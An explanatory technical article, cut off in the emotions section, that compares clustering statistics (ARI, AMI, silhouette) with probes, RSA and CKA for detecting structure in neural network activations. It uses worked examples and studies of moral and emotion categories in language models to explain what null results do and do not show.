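# When clustering and probe accuracy report no structure in a neural network: partition-based and graded statistics compared

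## The statistics and what a null result means

A neural network represents each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, as long lists of numbers, which researchers study to learn how the network organizes what it processes. Some statistics sort the inputs into groups and compare the groups with known categories. Others measure how far apart the inputs lie, or how much of some property each one has. The two kinds can give different results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, clustered a language model's internal responses to moral sentences. The clusters matched the sentences' moral categories at close to chance level, scoring at best 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers trained on such responses, detected every category with near-perfect accuracy.

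The probe and clustering results are not fully comparable. The probe accuracies come from a smaller model of the same family, and each probe separated one moral category from neutral text, while the clustering score depended on telling the categories apart. Still, a researcher who had run only the clustering might have concluded that the model does not represent these categories at all. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what each statistic computes.

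### Activations, layers and labels

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list of numbers called an activation. OLMo-2 1B, the smaller model in the moral study, has 16 layers, and each activation contains 2,048 numbers. A language model produces one activation per layer for every token (a word or part of a word), so Reblitz-Richardson averaged over the tokens to get a single activation per sentence at each layer.

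An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If a layer responds similarly to two inputs, their points lie close together. The activations for n inputs form a table X with one row per input and one column per number in the activation.

Labels are facts about the inputs that the researcher knows independently of the network, such as that a photograph shows an animal or that a city has a certain population. Category labels assign each input to exactly one group, and the resulting division is called a partition. A partition-based statistic uses only group membership or whether each decision is right or wrong, while a graded statistic uses how far apart the items are or how much of a property each one has.

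### Partition-based statistics

Hard clustering partitions the data by assigning every item to one cluster. A common method is k-means, for which the researcher supplies the activations and chooses the number of clusters, k. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which uses clusters of activations to look for concepts, sets k to 1,000 for single tokens and to 50 for summaries of whole inputs. The algorithm places k centers in the space and assigns each activation to the nearest center by straight-line distance. It then moves each center to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. k-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any.

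The silhouette takes activations and a partition and scores how well separated the clusters are. For each item, let "own" be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster, and "other" its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

(other − own) / max(own, other),

and the average over all items is the score. Values near 1 indicate tight clusters with wide gaps between them. At 0, items lie as close to a neighboring cluster as to their own. The silhouette needs no labels, and researchers often use it to choose k.

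The adjusted Rand index (ARI) takes two partitions of the same items, typically the clusters and the labels, and asks about every pair of items whether the two partitions agree on putting them together. Four counts hold all the information:

- a, the pairs that are together in both partitions;
- b, the pairs that are together in the first partition only;
- c, the pairs that are together in the second partition only;
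- d, the pairs that are apart in both.

The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, (a + d) / (a + b + c + d). Its weakness is that two unrelated partitions also agree on many pairs. The adjustment subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales, so that the index becomes (Rand − expected) / (1 − expected). "Expected" here means the average over random partitions with the same group sizes. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, give the result in terms of the four counts:

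ARI = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)].

The same formula gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average. *Characterizing and comparing external measures for the assessment of cluster analysis* (2021) notes that the index can also be negative, when two partitions agree less than expected by chance.

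An ARI near zero can occur even when there is a fair amount of agreement on individual items. For example, eight sentences, four about care and four about fairness, might be split into two clusters that each contain three sentences of one kind and one of the other. There are 28 pairs, with a = 6, b = 6, c = 6 and d = 10. The Rand index is 16/28, or 0.57, but the ARI is only 0.125, even though six of the eight sentences are in the cluster where their kind is the majority. Large groups also dominate the count, since a group of 100 items contributes 4,950 pairs and a group of 10 contributes 45. Warrens and van der Hoef conclude that the ARI mostly reflects agreement on the large clusters and gives little to no information about small ones.

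Adjusted mutual information (AMI) also compares two partitions, but it measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. Random clusters also reduce this uncertainty a little, especially when there are many small ones, so AMI corrects for chance in the same way as the ARI. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) describes the general correction, which sets the maximum at 1 and the average for unrelated partitions at 0. The 0.032 in the moral study is an AMI.

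Probe accuracy instead measures how well known labels can be read off the activations. The researcher trains a linear probe on activations and their labels. Training finds a vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation, and a constant b. The probe's score for an activation x is w·x + b, and it predicts "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold and "no" otherwise. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on items not used in training.

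When a language model writes out its reasoning, activations from the same chain of reasoning strongly resemble one another, so a probe can score misleadingly well if it is tested on chains it was trained on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore divides the questions into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. A probe can also do well by memorizing which words carry which label. To check for this, researchers use control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and measure how well a probe learns them, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

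### Graded statistics

Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In the study of written-out reasoning, copying an activation from the reasoning into a run without reasoning leads LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the study's two language models, to the correct answer for only 17% of activations. A probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time without having learned anything.

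AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It uses the probe's scores before any threshold is applied and gives the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. A probe that always predicts failure gets 0.5, which is chance, and a perfect ranking gets 1. In a typical case, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.953 at layer 16 of 32 for a probe that separates questions a language model can answer from those it can't, using the activation just before the answer begins. With shuffled labels, the AUROC falls to about 0.5. AUROC lies between the partition-based and graded families because it still divides items into two labeled groups but also depends on the order of their scores.

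For a label that is a quantity, the probe becomes a regression: the weighted sum predicts the quantity itself. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true value for item i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. On held-out items, a probe that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe a version for comparing two networks, in which every column of one activation table is predicted from all the columns of the other.

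Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It does not try to predict anything. The researcher computes the distance between the activations of every pair of items and writes the results in a square table, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls a representational dissimilarity matrix. A second table covers the same items in the same order, and it can come from another network, from people's similarity ratings or from the labels (0 for a pair in the same category, 1 for a pair in different ones). RSA is the correlation between the two tables, with each pair counted once:

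RSA = corr(Dᵢⱼ, Mᵢⱼ) over all pairs i < j,

where D and M are the two tables. Some researchers correlate the distances themselves and others only their rank order. Overall scale drops out. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates the point with Madison and São Paulo, two cities of very different size whose layouts could nonetheless be alike.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities instead of distances. In the linear form, the similarity of two items is the dot product of their activations, after the researcher has subtracted the mean from every column. For two centered activation tables X and Y over the same items, Kornblith and colleagues define

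CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They also show that the numerator equals a sum over pairs of items: the similarity of each pair in X times its similarity in Y. The result lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if one rotates either set of points or multiplies all its coordinates by the same number, but it does change if one stretches some directions more than others. ARI, RSA and linear CKA all turn out to be sums over the same pairs of items, so one can write them in a common notation.

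### Where the labels enter

These statistics may differ most in how they use the labels. A probe is supervised, and its training searches all directions in the activation space for one along which the labels separate. k-means is unsupervised and forms its groups without the labels. The ARI and AMI then compare the finished groups with the labels. RSA and CKA fall in between, because one of their two inputs can be a table built from the labels, but neither statistic fits any weights to it.

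| Statistic | Family | Role of the labels | Value when there is no relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of k-means clusters | Partition-based | None | Near 0, often a little above |
| ARI, AMI | Partition-based | Comparison after clustering | 0 on average |
| Probe accuracy | Partition-based | Training and scoring | Share of the most common label |
| AUROC of a probe | Between the two | Training and scoring | 0.5 |
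| Regression R², held out | Graded | Training and scoring | 0 or below |
| RSA | Graded | Optional second table, no fitting | 0 on average |
| Linear CKA | Graded | Optional second table, no fitting | Above 0, approaching 0 with many items |

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a study of image networks, notes that a linear probe, guided by labels, can divide the data even where the points have uniform density. The study's own clustering method looks for density peaks and finds clusters only if sparser regions separate the peaks.

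The probe and the clustering measure different things, so this does not make the probe the better instrument. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained language models on one task after another and measured how much they forgot. The models' own output layer suggested severe forgetting, a fresh probe on the same activations recovered nearly everything, and clustering gave a result in between. In their account, the probe measures what a new supervised readout can recover, and the clustering approximates how separable the classes are without any trained readout. Neither measures what the model uses. As the work on concept learning cited above points out, a property can be decodable from the activations without the model relying on it.

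Labels help much more with some concepts than with others. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared supervised probes with a method that contrasts the centers of groups of activations and needs no labels. The unsupervised method reached roughly 97% of the supervised probes' performance. It failed mainly on a few concepts, and on three of these (threat severity, causation and authorization) the supervised probes did as well as usual or better. However, the supervised probes had 400 training examples in spaces of 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, which gave them enough freedom to fit the training labels perfectly.

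### Four readings of a null result

A null result is a failure to detect structure, such as an ARI near 0, a probe at chance, or an RSA correlation indistinguishable from zero. It does not establish that the structure is absent, and at least four situations can produce it.

**The information is missing.** This is the usual reading of a null result, and it is sometimes right. In the study of known and unknown questions, the probe that reached 0.953 in the middle of the network scored about 0.5 at layer 0, before the network had done any processing. Since the same test on the same questions succeeded at a later layer, the natural explanation is that the information was absent at layer 0. But a failed linear probe only rules out information that a linear probe could have found. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that even when a network builds its activations by adding up concepts, each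 with its own direction, a linear probe may fail to recover them if the concepts outnumber the dimensions. For linear recovery, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of concepts active at once.

**The information is present but does not form groups.** Suppose a network arranges cities along a line by temperature, evenly spaced from coldest to hottest. Regression recovers the temperatures exactly. k-means still cuts the line into k pieces, but nothing in the data marks where the cuts should fall. Categories can also be present locally without forming separate clusters. The study of image networks examined iGPT, a network that learned to generate images without any labels, on photographs from 300 classes. The ARI between its clusters and the classes was essentially zero at every layer. But around layer 20, about 35% of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbors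 belonged to the same class, compared with about 0.3% for a random arrangement.

**The information is present but varies too little to detect.** Statistics that work from distances weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Kornblith and colleagues observe that distances between activations depend mainly on the large principal components, the directions of greatest variation. A property's variance share, the fraction of all the variation that it accounts for, can be tiny even when the property is perfectly readable.

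For example, suppose a yes-or-no property sets one coordinate to +0.5 or −0.5, and 1,000 other coordinates vary independently, each following a normal distribution with variance 1. The property then accounts for 0.025% of the variance. The average squared distance is 2,000 between two items with the same value of the property and 2,001 between two items with different values, while squared distances vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 89. A probe that reads the one relevant coordinate makes no errors. k-means with two clusters does not split the items on that coordinate even with unlimited data, because splitting on any of the other 1,000 reduces the distances within clusters by more. Reblitz-Richardson gives a similar explanation for the near-chance AMI in the moral study, saying that the categories are not "the dominant axis of variation".

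**The test lacked power.** Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical researchers against misreading non-significant results, and their warning applies directly to probes. A yes-or-no probe with 16 balanced test items needs at least 12 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. A probe whose true accuracy is 70% would fall short of that, and so give a null result, about 55% of the time.

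A test's power can even be zero. Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the six moral categories fall into the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. There are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and no data could have made the result significant at the 5% level. The paper therefore calls its null result underpowered and does not claim that the grouping is absent.

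These situations can occur together, and distinguishing them requires measurements beyond the null result. If a probe succeeds where clustering failed, the information is present. Adding an artificial effect of known size to the data shows whether the test can detect an effect of that size.

### No structure and no difference

Researchers also report a different kind of null result when they compare two networks, or one network before and after further training, and find no difference. The baseline is then the other network's score rather than chance, so two networks can score the same because both have the structure or because neither does.

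The RSA and CKA scales are easy to read backwards. When either method compares two networks, a score near 0 means that the analysis found no shared organization, and a score near 1 means that it found little difference between them.

A finding of no difference can also be uninformative. If two probes both reach 100%, accuracy cannot show whether one network separates the classes more widely than the other. Similarly, Kim and colleagues note that their fresh probe, whose results barely changed during training, cannot distinguish an activation space that stayed the same from one that shifted but remained decodable. Their clustering did detect a shift in the activation space.

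Some statistics cannot detect differences between networks under certain conditions. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for any similarity index that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations (any reversible stretching, shearing or rotation of the activation space). If the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are items, and the items are linearly independent, every network gets the same score. The theorem does not apply to linear CKA because uneven stretching changes its value.

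To support the claim that two networks are alike, a researcher has to say how large a difference would matter and show that the data rule out a difference of that size. A narrow confidence interval around zero can show this, but a p-value above 0.05 does not.

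## How ARI, RSA and CKA use the same pairs of items differently

ARI, RSA and linear CKA can each be written as a comparison of two square tables with one row and one column per item. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as an inner function that fills in the tables and an outer function that compares them, and the same description fits ARI and linear CKA.

Let Pᵢⱼ and Qᵢⱼ be the entries for items i and j in the two tables. The comparison then has the form

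score = Σ (Pᵢⱼ − baseline)(Qᵢⱼ − baseline) / scale,

where the sum runs over pairs of items and the scale makes a perfect match score 1. The statistics differ in what goes into the tables, in the baseline, and in whether an item's pairing with itself counts.

| Statistic | Entry for items i and j | Baseline | Item paired with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 1 if in the same group, otherwise 0 | Mean of the whole table | Left out |
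| RSA, Pearson correlation | Distance | Mean of the whole table | Left out |
| RSA, cosine similarity | Distance | None | Adds nothing (distance 0) |
| Linear CKA | Dot product | Mean of each row and column | Included |

Cosine similarity is a correlation computed without first subtracting the mean. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, base the choice of similarity measure on what the theory predicts. They recommend a rank correlation if the theory predicts only which distances are larger. Pearson correlation suits a theory that predicts distances up to an unknown scale and offset, and cosine similarity suits one for which a distance of zero is meaningful.

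### ARI as Cohen's kappa

If pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ the share expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

To get from kappa to ARI, treat each partition as a rater who judges every pair of items as "together" or "apart". With the four counts from before (a pairs together in both partitions, b in the first only, c in the second only, d apart in both) and N pairs in total,

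pₒ = (a + d) / N and pₑ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N².

*On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* (Warrens, 2008) showed that substituting these into kappa and simplifying gives the ARI formula.

A rearrangement makes the number easier to interpret. Let e = (a + b)(a + c) / N be the number of pairs that two unrelated partitions would both join on average, and let m be the mean of (a + b) and (a + c), the numbers of pairs that each partition joins. Then

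ARI = (a − e) / (m − e).

The count d now appears only through N. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) also points out that, once the group sizes are fixed, only the number of pairs that both partitions join depends on how the partitions relate, and the chance correction cancels the rest.

This also connects ARI to RSA. Suppose a researcher runs RSA on the two tables of zeros and ones. The Pearson correlation is

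(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

which has the same ad − bc on top as ARI and differs only in the scale. The two are equal whenever both partitions join the same number of pairs. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, show how they relate otherwise. Take the share of one partition's joined pairs that the other also joins, corrected for chance, and then the same share in the opposite direction. ARI is the harmonic mean of these two numbers and the correlation is their geometric mean.

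In practice the gap is usually small. Warrens and van der Hoef ran k-means on 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, which belong to eight classes by location in the cell. Their pair counts give an ARI of 0.731 and a correlation of 0.735. The clustering had only four clusters, one of which combined 34 of the 35 proteins in one class with most of another class. The score is still high because a single class of 143 proteins supplies two-thirds of the same-class pairs. RSA against category labels also gives large classes extra weight, because a class of 143 fills 10,153 entries of the table.

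Small differences between indices can still change which algorithm ranks higher. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 datasets and checked which of two algorithms scored higher on each index. ARI and the correlation disagreed in 8.3% of comparisons. The choice of partition-based statistic also changed the ranking in a news service that groups articles into events. AMI was higher for one algorithm (0.78 against 0.75) and ARI for the other (0.62 against 0.60). The algorithm with the higher ARI did better in a trial with users.

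ARI and RSA give nearly the same value on tables of zeros and ones, so most of the disagreement between them must come from converting distances into zeros and ones.

### Example A: an order that the clusters cut in the wrong places

Eight items lie on a line, and their labels rise from left to right.

| Position | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

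Items with the same label are 2 apart, while neighbors with different labels are only 0.4 apart. k-means with k = 4 therefore groups the close neighbors. Its best solution is {0}, {2, 2.4}, {4.4, 4.8}, {6.8, 7.2, 9.2}, or its mirror image. The total squared distance to the cluster centers is 3.47, compared with 8 when the items are grouped by label.

The clusters join five pairs and the labels join four, but they share only one pair (7.2 and 9.2). Chance would produce 5 × 4 / 28 = 0.71 shared pairs on average, so ARI = (1 − 0.71) / (4.5 − 0.71) = 0.08. In terms of kappa, the two partitions agree on 75% of pairs, compared with 73% expected by chance.

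The graded statistics give a very different result. RSA, computed as the Pearson correlation between the 28 distances and the 28 label differences, is 0.77. A regression that predicts the label from the position has an R² of 0.88 when fitted to all eight items, and 0.80 when it predicts each item's label from a fit to the other seven.

One can also convert the two tables to zeros and ones separately and see how much each conversion lowers the correlation. The entries below are all Pearson correlations over the same 28 pairs.

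| | Differences in label kept | Labels cut to same or different |
|---|---|---|
| Distances kept | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Distances cut to k-means clusters | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Cutting only the labels or only the activations into groups removes more than half of the correlation. Cutting the labels makes a pair labeled 1 and 4 count the same as a pair labeled 1 and 2, so longer distances between activations no longer correspond to larger differences between labels. Cutting the activations discards the differences in distance instead, and it also sets the group boundaries by those distances rather than by the labels. A researcher who clusters the activations but keeps the ordered labels would still miss most of the relation.

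The result also holds with more items. If the same pattern continues to 80 items with 40 labels, and k is 40, ARI falls to 0.01 while RSA rises above 0.99.

### Why RSA and CKA can disagree

RSA starts from distances and CKA from dot products, but for any two items the squared distance is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ.

The term xᵢ·xᵢ is constant along row i of the table, and xⱼ·xⱼ down column j. Double centering, which subtracts the mean of every row and then of every column, removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centered table of dot products. Dividing by the scale cancels the factor −2. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, concludes that linear CKA is the same as RSA on squared distances if RSA uses double centering and cosine similarity.

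Most RSA studies do not double center, which can matter a great deal. Suppose one network places three items at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second.

- Linear CKA is 0, because the two sets of positions are uncorrelated.
- RSA with cosine similarity is 1/3. Distances are never negative, so even unrelated tables overlap, and Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane scores below 1/3.
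- RSA with Pearson correlation is −1, because the pair that lies farthest apart in the first network coincides in the second.

So the three statistics, calculated correctly from the same six numbers, indicate no relation, a modest similarity or a perfect reversal. CKA cannot show a reversal because it is never negative.

The baseline also affects how much each distance counts. Diedrichsen and colleagues point out that distances are not independent measurements, since the distances from item 1 to items 2 and 3 both depend on item 1. When there are no true differences and the noise is equal and independent, the estimates of two such distances correlate at 0.25. The errors therefore add up in the average of all distances, which with 40 items is 40 times as variable as most other patterns in the table. Correcting for this dependence before taking the cosine similarity of squared distances gives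 linear CKA. Ordinary Pearson RSA removes the average distance but otherwise treats the distances as independent. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, ignoring the dependence led to 3–12% fewer correct choices between theories.

The statistics can also disagree because CKA includes each item's pairing with itself. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance* that these pairs push the estimate upward, and they prove that no estimator of CKA is unbiased. The effect is strongest with few items and many dimensions. If two activation tables contain independent normal random numbers, with n items and p dimensions each, the expected sums give a CKA of about p / (p + n). For 100 items in 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.91, while Pearson RSA on the same tables would average about 0.

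CKA and RSA often agree well on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, repeated its main analyses with a CKA estimate that corrects for the self-pairs. Across brain regions, the CKA and Pearson RSA scores correlated at 0.91. But CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in a region that responds to objects and lower alignment in early visual areas. The study attributes these differences to CKA's greater weight on a few dominant directions.

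When linear CKA is exactly 1, RSA on squared distances is also 1, because the centered tables of dot products are proportional and so the squared distances are too. A CKA very close to 1 therefore usually comes with a high RSA. At lower scores, which include any null result, the two measures can disagree, as they do for the three items above.

### Example B: a readable feature with little variance

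Suppose equal numbers of items lie at the four points (5, 0.5), (5, −0.5), (−5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5), and each item is labeled by the sign of its second coordinate. A linear probe that uses the second coordinate classifies every item correctly.

k-means with two clusters splits the items on the first coordinate, where the gap is ten units wide instead of one. With n items, the ARI between these clusters and the labels is −1/(n − 2), which is practically zero for large n.

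In this case RSA does no better. The squared distance between two items is 100 if their first coordinates differ, plus 1 if their labels differ. Over many pairs, the two differences are independent and each occurs about half the time. The correlation between squared distance and difference in label is then 1 / √(100² + 1²), or about 0.01.

Linear CKA is also 0.01, and its formula shows why. Let λₖ be the variance of the activations along principal component k, and rₖ the correlation between the label and that component. For a single label, the definition of CKA reduces to

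CKA = Σ λₖrₖ² / √(Σ λₖ²),

while for a regression fitted to the same items

R² = Σ rₖ².

The regression's R² is the sum of the label's squared correlations with the components, however little the activations vary along each one. CKA weights each squared correlation by the component's variance. Here the variances are 25 and 0.25, and the label correlates perfectly with the second component and not at all with the first. So R² is 1 and CKA is 0.25 / √(25² + 0.25²) = 0.01. Rescaling both coordinates to equal variance would raise CKA and RSA to 0.71 and leave R² unchanged.

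The low CKA can also be understood as an average over tasks. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Harvey and co-authors showing that the distance corresponding to CKA equals the average difference between decoded signals over random tasks. One perfectly decodable label is one task among many, and most random tasks depend mainly on the first coordinate.

RSA, unlike linear CKA, also lets the researcher choose the distance. In example B, using plain distances instead of squared ones raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.05, and using a rank correlation raises it to 0.45. The rank correlation is this high only because the items lie at exactly four points, so a difference of 1 in squared distance always changes the rank. Adding random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the first coordinate lowers it to about 0.09. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) measured how scores change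 with the number of experimental conditions and found that changing the distance convention altered the slope for RSA by a factor of 2.5 but did not change the slope for CKA.

### Example C: clear groups in an unexpected order

Three tight groups of equal size, A, B and C, lie on a line at 0, 10 and 1. A theory predicts the order A, B, C, so the researcher labels the groups 1, 2 and 3.

k-means with three clusters recovers the groups exactly, and ARI is 1. It would also be 1 if the groups lay at 0, 1 and 10, or at the corners of a triangle, because a table of zeros and ones contains nothing about where groups lie relative to each other. A perfect ARI therefore supports the claim that the groups exist and has no bearing on the predicted order.

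RSA between the distances and the differences in label is 0.21 with many items per group. The correlation is positive because a third of all pairs lie within a group, where both the distance and the difference in label are zero. These pairs produce a positive correlation under any order of the groups, so the 0.21 is not even weak support for the theory. RSA would have been 0.74 if the theory had put A in the middle and 0.81 if it had put C there, which is the true order, so the predicted order scores lowest of the three. With one average activation per group, only the three distances between groups remain, and RSA is −0.99.

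CKA and the regression's R² are both 0.01 here, because with a single dimension the CKA formula above reduces to the squared correlation between position and label, which equals R². CKA and RSA disagree again, and the CKA value is the less misleading of the two.

RSA detects the groups if one tests for them. Replacing the ordered labels with same-or-different labels raises the RSA score from 0.21 to 0.69. The score stays below 1 because the distances between groups vary (10, 9 and 1), while the labels treat them as equal. Linear CKA against these labels is also below 1, at 0.71, for the same reason.

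A nonlinear form of CKA closes this gap. It replaces the dot product with exp(−‖x − x′‖² / ℓ), where the researcher chooses the length scale ℓ. Williams shows that this is equivalent to RSA on distances that level off once they are large, again with double centering. With ℓ = 0.1, the three distances between groups become practically equal, the table becomes zeros and ones, and CKA against the same-or-different labels reaches 1. As ℓ shrinks, a graded statistic can become nearly partition-based, losing the order of the groups.

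The table below collects the results, with RSA on plain distances in A and C and on squared distances in B.

| Example | ARI of k-means clusters | RSA | Linear CKA | Regression R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordered items, misplaced gaps | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B: readable feature, little variance | About 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C: clear groups, wrong order predicted | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

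Neither family is more sensitive in general. Clustering loses the order in A, and the graded statistics score low in C because the order they were given is wrong, even though the groups are perfectly distinct. In B, RSA and CKA fail along with k-means, while regression, which is also graded, succeeds along with the probe, so the results do not divide by family. Succeeding in B requires giving extra weight to a direction in which the activations vary little, and only the methods that fit weights to the labels can do that.

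## Categories that probes read out and clustering does not recover

In example B, k-means did not recover a category that a probe could read perfectly, because the activations varied far more along another direction. The same thing can happen in trained networks, but it is harder to say how often, because few studies run the probe and the clustering on the same activations with the same labels.

### When k-means picks out a category

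k-means minimizes the total squared distance between the items and their cluster centers. For any partition, the variance of the activations is the sum of two parts, the variance within the groups and the variance between the group means, so shrinking the first part enlarges the second. The best k-means solution is therefore the partition whose group means account for the most variance. A category comes out as a cluster only if no other partition into the same number of groups accounts for more.

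One can work out how far apart two categories have to lie. Suppose that they are equally common, that they differ by a gap δ along one direction, and that each has little spread along it. Along all other directions the activations follow a normal distribution, and σ is the largest standard deviation among them. Splitting the items by category accounts for a variance of δ²/4. Cutting the most variable direction in the middle accounts for 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². With two clusters, k-means prefers the category only if

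δ²/4 > 0.64σ², which means δ > 1.6σ.

A linear probe's errors depend instead on the gap between the category means relative to the spread within each category along the same direction. If the gap is 1 and the standard deviation within each category is 0.1, the midpoint lies five standard deviations from either mean, and the probe makes almost no errors. k-means still fails to recover the category if the standard deviation along any unrelated direction exceeds 0.63.

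Adding clusters helps k-means recover a category, but slowly. If the data are normally distributed along a direction, cutting it into two slices accounts for 64% of the variance along it, three slices for 81% and four for 88%. Since each further slice gains less, k-means eventually does better by cutting a second direction, and later a third. A category with a modest share of the variance can then begin to show in the clusters, mixed with unrelated cuts.

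### Moral categories in OLMo-2

Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of the six "foundations" of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment. The foundations are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each pair matches a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote candidate pairs from hand-written examples, and automatic checks removed the weaker ones.

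Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, on only the moral sentences, without using their labels. The test used k-means and spectral clustering, a method that groups items by their links to similar items, and chose the number of clusters, between two and eight, by silhouette score. The AMI between the clusters and the foundations peaked at 0.032 at layer 11 and was near zero or slightly negative at most layers. The silhouette scores were only 0.06 to 0.08, so the clusters were barely separated.

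An AMI of 0.032 is roughly what a classifier would score if it sorted six equally common categories with about 30% accuracy and spread its errors evenly. Guessing would give 17% accuracy. Because 0.032 is the highest score among many layers, it is also biased slightly upward. Having too few clusters can't explain the low score, since even two clusters, each containing three complete foundations, would have an AMI of about 0.55.

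The probes did far better on their own task. In OLMo-2 1B, the probe for every foundation reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, and no probe scored below 87.5% at any layer. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through 8 of 64 parallel subnetworks at every layer, the lowest score was 81%. Probes on an untrained copy of OLMo-2 1B averaged 51%, so training produced the information the probes read. However, each test set contained only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

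Each probe only had to separate one foundation from neutral sentences, so a single detector of moral content in general could pass all six tests. Neither the paper's replication on the 7B model nor its clustering analysis includes a probe that sorts moral sentences by foundation, although the paper says that supervised probes separate the foundations with near-perfect accuracy.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such a probe would succeed. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and two probes can be compared by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 7 of the 1B model, the six moral directions had a mean cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), built in the same way, had a mean cosine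 of 0.013. The moral probes therefore share a component that the non-moral probes lack, but their directions are still far from identical.

The directions also depend heavily on the training sentences, so two probes can point in different directions simply because their sentences differ. This weakens the evidence for distinct foundations. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the directions again in the 7B model from a separate set of published moral vignettes, this time as differences between average activations. Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. These are lower than the mean cosine of 0.41 between directions for different foundations within the original dataset, which was computed by the same method but at a different layer.

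An intervention on the 7B model gives more direct support. Removing one foundation's direction from the activations harmed the model's continuations for that foundation more than for the others. The experiment did not test removing random directions for comparison, and Reblitz-Richardson calls it preliminary.

A probe could probably sort the moral foundations, but this study did not test it. Doing so would only require training one six-way probe on the same moral sentences, at the layer of the 7B model where clustering did best.

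The low AMI supports Reblitz-Richardson's claim that the foundations are not the main source of variation. Reblitz-Richardson also argues that the clusters instead reflect the moral content that all the foundations share, but the clustering included no neutral sentences. A component equally strong in every sentence shifts all the activations together, so shared moral content could produce clusters only if its strength varied between sentences. Differences in topic or wording seem at least as plausible an explanation, and the paper does not report what the sentences in each cluster have in common.

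### Emotions in seven language models

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, ran clustering and probes on the same activations with the same labels. They used 36,308 English Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, each labeled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They gave each comment to seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, in a prompt to identify its emotion. The activations came from the last position of the prompt, just before the model's answer.

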